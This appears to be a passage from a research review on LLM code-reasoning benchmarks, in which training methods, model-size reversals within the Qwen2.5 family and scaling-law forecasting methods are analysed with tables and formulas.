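| CodeI/O | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0 → 64.9 | 61.3 → 63.6 |
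| CodeI/O | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 54.9 → 62.8 | 53.0 → 58.4 |
| CodeI/O | Gemma 2 27B | 66.9 → 70.3 | 62.5 → 65.0 |
| CodeReasoner | Llama 3 8B | 39.3 → 71.0 | 42.4 → 67.9 |
| CodeReasoner | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.0 → 85.6 | 66.0 → 86.3 |
| CodeReasoner | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.6 → 91.2 | 73.9 → 86.8 |

After CodeReasoner's training, the 7B model beats Qwen2.5-72B on both CRUXEval tasks, so training for a particular skill can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. The gains don't extend to every kind of program reasoning, though. On REval's test of which line runs next, the 7B model gained only 1.7 points and the 14B model lost 0.4.

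After both received the same training, the 14B model still beat the 7B model on all eight of Tang and colleagues' tests. But its lead on CRUXEval's input prediction shrank from 7.9 points to 0.5, so a small disadvantage elsewhere in its training could have reversed the order.

The results for models trained on QwQ's explanations also bear on DexBench's conclusion about reasoning models. Imitating those explanations alone raised the 7B model's output prediction score from 61.0% to 75.1%. Even with its failures removed by Tang and colleagues, a teacher that could not reason about execution would probably not have produced such a gain.

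Researchers have since tried to reward the steps as well as the answer. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ExecVerify, which also rewards a model for correctly predicting the next line and the values of variables. The paper criticizes ExecVerify for scoring each prediction separately, which lets a model earn credit for steps that contradict one another. The paper also describes CWM, a 32B model whose developers included Python traces in its main training instead of adding them at the end.

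### Training that helps one task and harms the other

DexBench's 72B model matches its sibling on the forward task but not on the backward task. Tang and colleagues produced a similar split by changing training alone. When they stopped after the imitation stage, the 7B model's CRUXEval score rose by 14 points on output prediction but fell by 20 on input prediction, from 66.0% to 45.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised input prediction to 86.3%. (Tang and colleagues' discussion names output prediction as the task that got worse, but their table of scores and their worked example both point to input prediction.)

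In the worked example, the function accepts either a string or a list. The model trained only to imitate QwQ identified both options but repeated itself endlessly without settling on one. This problem would matter less in output prediction, which has a single right answer. About 35% of replies exceeded the length limit at the start of reinforcement learning, and about 5% did by the end.

Other experiments show a weaker form of the same split:

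- Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on output prediction alone. Its CRUXEval output score rose by 5.6 points, while its input score fell by 0.2.
- Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried five training mixes that contained outputs or traces. All five raised output prediction, and four of them lowered input prediction, by 1.1 to 3.5 points.
- In *SemCoder* (2024), the base version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 7.3 points above the instruction-tuned version on input prediction but only 2.8 points above it on output prediction.

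Most of these differences are small enough that each could be noise. Together with CodeReasoner's 20-point fall, they suggest that practice at following programs forwards doesn't reliably help a model find inputs, and that input prediction may be easier to damage than output prediction.

### How much data, and which kind

The amount of training can matter as well as the type. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, He, Shafique and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on increasing numbers of a reasoning model's solutions to programming-contest problems. Scores on such problems first fell and then rose steeply. If two models from the same family were trained on the same number of examples but needed different numbers to get past the dip, the one still in it would look worse. Nobody has shown that the dip comes later for larger models, and the study tested writing code rather than reasoning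 about programs.

With enough data, this kind of distillation can raise scores far more than doubling a model's size does. *rStar-Coder* raised Qwen2.5-7B from 17.4% to 57.3% on LiveCodeBench and Qwen2.5-14B from 23.3% to 62.5%. Both models gained more than 39 points, while the gap between them stayed between 5 and 6 points. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reached 61.8% on the same benchmark by imitation alone. *Seed-Coder* (2025) stopped distillation early to leave room for reinforcement learning, which then added 14.6 points to its 8B model's score.

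The correctness of training examples seems to matter little. Correctness made no difference in experiments by He and colleagues, and Ahmad and colleagues got lower scores after using code execution to filter their examples. When Li and colleagues discarded DeepSeek-V2.5's wrong explanations, the average score was 56.5%, compared with 56.7% for a random subset of similar size. A few more errors in one model's training data would therefore be a weak explanation for a large gap between sibling models.

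The complexity of the training code could also matter. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, fine-tuned six models of 3B to 14B from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They divided code into five levels of complexity, with 8,087 examples at each level, and made a sixth set of the same size that mixed all five. They did this with two measures of complexity and two sources of code, giving 24 combinations of model, measure and source. In 20 of these (83%), training on at least one single-level set gave better results than training on the mixed set.

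This headline result is exactly what chance would produce. If all six sets were equally good, the mixed set would come first one time in six, and at least one of the other five would beat it the remaining 83% of the time. The study also found that the Qwen models did best with code of similar complexity from both sources, while Mistral 7B did best with very simple or very complex code. But the tests covered maths and general reasoning, not program execution, so the results are weak evidence about performance on DexBench.

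### Could a training difference produce the reversal?

A difference in training could be large enough to explain why the 72B model trails on DexBench's backward task with a single try. That gap is about the same as the 20 points that the 7B model lost on input prediction when CodeReasoner's training stopped early. An effect of that size could outweigh the 72B model's slight advantage on most coding tests.

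No direct evidence shows that Alibaba trained these two models differently in any relevant way. A general weakness at finding inputs should also have appeared on CRUXEval's input prediction, where the two models tied. The failure that Tang and colleagues found doesn't fit well either, because the 72B model's replies were short in Srivastava and colleagues' arithmetic tests. If training is responsible, its effect must be narrow, perhaps limited to DexBench's wording or the way arguments are requested.

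A simpler possibility is that DexBench compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Hasanov and colleagues don't name the variants, and they cite the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for both Qwen2.5 models. The choice of variant can greatly affect scores on one test and barely affect them on another. In *SemCoder*'s results, the base and instruction-tuned versions of StarCoder2 15B score within 0.2 points of each other on both CRUXEval tasks, but on LiveCodeBench's output prediction task, the base version scores 34.7% and the tuned one 8.1%.

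Testing the base and tuned versions of both Qwen2.5 sizes on DexBench would help separate some of these explanations. If the 72B model trails the smaller one only in its tuned form, post-training is the likely cause. If it trails in both forms, the next step would be to give both sizes the same short CodeReasoner-style training. If the gap disappeared after about 17,000 examples, it was probably not caused by a lasting limit of the larger model.

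## Theory, models trained from scratch and forecasts

Comparing Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen2.5-72B can't show whether size alone makes a model reason worse, because the two may also differ in training. Researchers can avoid this problem, at least for small models, by training many sizes from scratch on the same data. In one such study, the largest models reasoned worse than mid-sized ones, but only after very long training.

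### A U-shaped loss on knowledge graphs

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on knowledge graphs. These store facts as triples of two entities and a relation, such as "DC, is the capital of, USA". They tested each model on triples that were missing from its training data but followed from others in it. For example, a model trained on the facts that A is B's father and B is C's father should be able to infer that A is C's grandfather. Each test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

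One graph came from Freebase, a large database of general facts, and had 310,116 triples about 14,505 entities. The models used Meta's Llama architecture and ranged from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. As models grew, loss on the training triples fell steadily, but loss on the unseen triples fell and then rose, especially after many training steps. Accuracy dropped beyond a certain model size. A U-shaped loss corresponds to an inverted U in scores, which DexBench's open models seem to show.

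The cause was overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at new ones. The table below uses invented numbers to show how overfitting can change the way loss varies with model size. Each number is a loss on unseen triples, so lower is better.

| Model | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
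| Medium | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The large model is the best of the three after 3,000 steps but the worst after 10,000, because it learned faster and then overfitted. If every model stops at its best checkpoint, the large model ties with the medium one and the U-shaped curve disappears.

### The optimal model size

Wang and colleagues define the optimal model size by best checkpoints. For a graph G, it is

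$$N^*(G) = \min\{N : \ell_{\text{best}}(N, G) \le \ell_{\text{best}}(G) + \epsilon\}$$

Here ℓ_best(N, G) is the lowest test loss that a model with N parameters reaches at any point in training, ℓ_best(G) is the lowest that a model of any size reaches, and ε is a small tolerance. The optimal size is the smallest one whose lowest loss is within ε of ℓ_best(G), which is the medium size in the invented table. A larger model isn't necessarily worse. Wang and colleagues note that larger models can match the best performance but aren't needed for it, and that the U appears only under prolonged training.

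They also prove that, as the training budget grows, the smallest model size that does nearly as well as any other settles at N*(G). They assume that every smaller model falls short by a clear margin, but not that larger models get worse.

### Bits per parameter

The optimal size depends on the graph. It rose when the researchers added triples, entities or types of relation, but barely changed with the number of logical rules behind the graph. To combine these effects, Wang and colleagues define graph search entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty someone would face while wandering through the graph:

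$$H(G) = N_e\,(\log \lambda + H^r(G))$$

N_e is the number of entities. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which entities are connected, and it measures how quickly the number of possible routes multiplies with each step. H^r(G) is the uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow.

In a graph with 100,000 entities and a λ of 64, each step involves 6 bits of uncertainty about the next entity, since 2⁶ is 64. If the relation adds another 4 bits, the graph's search entropy is 100,000 × 10, or one million bits.

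The researchers found that the optimal model size for their synthetic graphs grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit, or roughly 0.008 bits per parameter. A million-bit graph would therefore need about 125 million parameters. A straight line fitted the synthetic graphs fairly well (R² = 0.85) and came close to the optimal size for the Freebase graph.

Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found that models can memorise about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, 250 times the figure Wang and colleagues found for reasoning. Wang and colleagues think the difference arises partly because reasoning over facts is harder than storing them. But the two studies measure information in different ways, so the ratio doesn't show how much harder reasoning is.

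### Why this may not carry over to code models

If the same rule held for Qwen2.5, an optimum at 32B would imply training data with a search entropy of about 260 million bits, or a graph of about 26 million entities at 10 bits per entity. Nobody has measured the search entropy of Qwen2.5's data, and Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't apply directly to models trained on large text collections.

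Repetition is probably the most important difference. Each model trained for 10,000 steps, with 1,024 triples per step, on a set of 100,000 triples, so it saw the whole set about 100 times. Training also used no weight decay, a standard technique that can limit overfitting. Alibaba doesn't say how often Qwen2.5 saw each document, but with 18 trillion training tokens it had little need to repeat most documents 100 times. It fine-tuned the model on example answers for only two passes.

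The random numbers that stood for entities also matter because they prevent a model from using what it knows about one entity to learn about another. Programs, however, share keywords, methods and common patterns. When the researchers wrote the triples as English sentences instead, the trend was noisier. DexBench also lets models write out their reasoning, which the models in this study couldn't do.

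Overfitting would also poorly explain the pattern of Qwen2.5-72B's results. A model that had lost some general ability to reason about unfamiliar material should do worse on many tests, but the 72B model beats the 32B on L0-Bench's execution traces and BeyondBench's fresh puzzles, and clearly trails it only on DexBench's backward task.

### What larger models learn that smaller ones don't

In models trained from scratch on varied data, extra size helps most with rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) started with a small artificial problem in which one network learns 32 tasks at once. Some tasks appear far more often than others, and each task needs several internal features of varying usefulness. They proved that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied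 by the feature's strength.

Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%. Each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four on the common task. The rare task's strongest feature ranks fifth, so only a network with room for at least five features learns anything about the rare task.

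Small networks learn the rare task poorly because of interference as well as a lack of capacity. When a small network sees rare examples, it learns a little, but the next updates from common tasks overwrite what it learned. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce only weak updates. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples at once, which kept the total number of examples the same. The wide networks kept much of what they had learned until the next batch, while the narrow ones lost nearly all of it.

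They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, one on comparing tokens in a hidden order and the other on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock). Examples of the tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and these models also solved examples that were not in their training data.

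This suggests that Qwen2.5-72B should have an advantage on DexBench's backward task, because explanations of how to change an input to reach a particular branch are probably rare in training text, much rarer than code itself. But Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4B or models trained on far more than the most efficient amount of data. Their 4B model was trained on at most about 50 tokens per parameter, compared with 250 for Qwen2.5-72B if it was trained on all 18 trillion tokens.

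*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual recall. It proposes that a language model recalls a fact only if the fact's signal exceeds interference from other facts. The signal grows with how often the topic appears in training, and the interference is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the model's effective size. If effective size grows in proportion to parameters, going from 32B to 72B reduces interference by a third. The paper presents this account as consistent with its data, not as derived from first principles.

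### How much 40 billion extra parameters should help

Huang and colleagues also argue from the standard loss formula that a small enough model can never match a larger one, even with unlimited data. Whether this applies to the two Qwen models depends on the formula's constants. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 to their own models. The table uses these values to calculate the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the minimum possible for any model.

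| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 18 trillion | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.189 |
| 72B | 18 trillion | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 32B | 40.5 trillion | 0.109 | 0.064 | 0.173 |
| 32B | Unlimited | 0.109 | 0 | 0.109 |

At 18 trillion tokens, the 72B model has a lower loss than the 32B model, but the difference is only about 1.4% of the total loss, which includes a minimum of 1.69. Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameters alone implies a much larger difference of 6%. The 32B model would need about 75 trillion training tokens to match the 72B model's loss. These numbers are only a rough guide because the constants come from different training data.

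By this estimate, the 72B model has a small advantage from pretraining, which a modest difference in data or post-training could outweigh on a particular test.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

A forecaster who wants to predict a test score also needs to know how loss translates into scores. Lourie and colleagues, whose 2025 study appeared in the first section, looked for tasks on which scores roughly follow

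$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where y is the score, x is a measure of how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks fitted well, and any of the other 28 could mislead someone who had results from only a few small models.

The shape also depended on the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, where three showed clearly different trends. One of the three was BoolQ, the reading test in Hakim's brevity experiment. It showed an upward trend in one study and none in the other. The researchers attribute the missing trend to the models being too similar in loss.

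Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than those trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on a collection of programming languages.

DexBench's Qwen comparison has a weakness similar to that of the BoolQ result. It covers a 2.25-fold range of sizes, with one prompt and one way of choosing the target branch. CodeCrash found a near-tie between the same two sizes on input prediction, which suggests that a different set-up could change the trend. However, the 46 tasks can't provide a base rate for reversals in program reasoning, because the models in that study were much smaller and the tasks mostly tested other skills.

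### A formula that allows a bend

An ordinary power law can only rise or only fall. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single join, or "break", it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as the number of parameters. The constant a is the level that the first power law approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. The break is at d₁, and a smaller f₁ makes it sharper.

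When x is far below d₁, the large bracket is close to 1, so the error above a changes as x^(−c₀). When x is far above d₁, the bracket is close to (x/d₁)^(1/f₁). Raising that to the power −c₁f₁ gives (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the combined exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). If c₀ is 0.5 and c₁ is −0.9, the exponent goes from −0.5 to +0.4. The error then falls and later rises as models grow, which gives an inverted U in the score.

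This flexibility helps with real data. On a set of language tasks, Caballero and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated best on 75%, while no other formula they tested was best on more than 10%. But the formula has six constants with one break and nine with two. Testing two or three model sizes gives only two or three data points, so many different curves fit perfectly.

The next table shows two such curves for DexBench's joint scores on the CRUXEval items with five tries. Both assume that a is zero and have a sharp break at 32B, where the error starts to rise. Only one has a second break, at 72B, after which the error falls again with an exponent of −0.5.

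| Model | One break | Two breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 32B (measured) | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 72B (measured) | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 144B (hypothetical) | 18.5% | 57.1% |

Both curves match the measured scores exactly, but they differ by almost 39 points at 144B. Results for the 7B and 14B models wouldn't help to choose between them, because the curves are identical up to 72B. Only results for a model larger than 72B would help, and the open Qwen2.5 family doesn't have one.

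Running all seven Qwen2.5 sizes would still help to show whether 32B is a real peak, but it would give only seven data points for fitting the six constants in the one-break formula. Caballero and colleagues fitted results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted those of the eighth. This worked on some tasks, but they report that many others would need considerably more than seven sizes because results vary too much between training runs.

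A sharp break is also hard to predict. When the researchers trained small models to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the later results only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data up to about 415 examples. Scores from smaller Qwen2.5 models therefore might not have been enough to predict a sharp fall between 32B and 72B, and we can't tell from the fall whether scores recover at larger sizes.

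### Predictions from early or small runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that learned the shapes of scaling curves from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It uses a new model's scores from the first 20% of training, along with how well the model predicts individual words, to forecast the later scores. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve.

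The conventional curve did worse even though the researchers gave it the model's actual future loss. The curve's error was about four times as large for model families outside the original training runs as for repeat runs of familiar models. Broken neural scaling laws had the same problem. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 may therefore be unreliable for predicting a family with different data or architecture.

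The neural network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the conventional curve. This is a useful gain, but almost a quarter of the rankings were still wrong. The method has been tried only on classification tasks, not on tasks like DexBench's that require a written answer. It also predicts how one model's scores will change during training, not how a larger model in the same family will score.

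Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested whether much smaller models can predict the loss of larger ones. They fitted loss curves to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The results depended heavily on how well they tuned training settings such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. Poor tuning at one model size can therefore create a false bend in the scaling curve.

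Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This makes it less likely that Qwen2.5-72B suffered from poor settings, even though Alibaba had to extrapolate them from models of 14B or less. But the evidence is weak because Qwen2.5-72B is more than 500 times larger than the 134-million-parameter model.

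Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Fits to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged for larger models, because small errors in the estimated minimum loss matter more as models grow. The link between loss and ability also holds only while the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* is therefore much more useful for choosing between two architectures than for predicting the DexBench score of a new model family trained on new data.

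### A forecast from DexBench's own table

DexBench allows a simple test of how a reversal can mislead a forecaster. The forecaster could leave out the four closed models and use the nine open ones to predict the best score any model will reach. The natural starting point would be the joint scores with five tries, totaled over all 445 items.

| Model | Items solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 204 | 46% |
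| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 286 | 64% |
| Grok-4 | 356 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 370 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 396 | 89% |

A forecast based only on the first three rows, with scores peaking at around 32B and future models staying near 46%, would be 18 to 43 percentage points lower than the scores in the remaining rows. The error is largest on the hardest programs. On PythonSaga, Qwen2.5-32B solves 3 of 47 items and Claude Sonnet 4 solves 33. Across all 445 items, with a single try at each task, Qwen2.5-32B solves 62 and Claude Sonnet 4 solves 356.

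The closed models show that much higher scores were possible, but their sizes are undisclosed, so we can't tell whether more parameters produced those scores. The reader could still be right that adding parameters to Qwen2.5 beyond 32B doesn't help, but was wrong to treat a pattern across one family's sizes as a limit on all later models.

Later models could score higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 89%, although Hasanov and colleagues call the closed models' results upper bounds on achievable performance.

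### Forecasts by parameters, compute and date

A forecast by parameter count predicts how a larger model in the same family would score with similar data and post-training, so a reversal within a family is directly relevant. Someone predicting a hypothetical 144B Qwen2.5 model's score on the backward task should expect a lower score than if the 72B model had scored highest, and should allow for a very wide range of outcomes. The reversal should change forecasts for other program-reasoning tests much less, because L0-Bench shows the 72B model ahead of the 32B on a typical run and Llama-3.1 still improving at 405B.

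The effect of extra compute depends on how the developer uses it. If both Qwen models were trained on the same 18 trillion tokens, the 72B model used 2.25 times as much training compute as the 32B model, so the reversal shows that using the extra compute for more parameters did not raise the DexBench score. With the same compute, the developer could instead have trained a 32B model on 40.5 trillion tokens. By the rough estimate above, its avoidable loss would have been 0.173, close to the 72B model's 0.163. The developer could also use the extra compute for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning at answer time.

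More compute can't lower the best score a developer can achieve, because the developer can always train the smaller model and leave the remaining compute unused. A reversal can still make extra compute less valuable if the developer has no better use for it. A developer who trains only the largest size, assuming it will be the best, can also end up with a worse model than a smaller size would have given.

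Date forecasts predict the best available model's score in a given month or year. Old models usually remain available for a while, so the best score doesn't fall when a larger model in the same family does worse. Better training can also raise scores without increasing model size, as it did when CodeReasoner's 7B model overtook Qwen2.5-72B on CRUXEval. For these forecasts, the strongest recent models' scores on hard programs are much better evidence than how two models from 2024 rank against each other.
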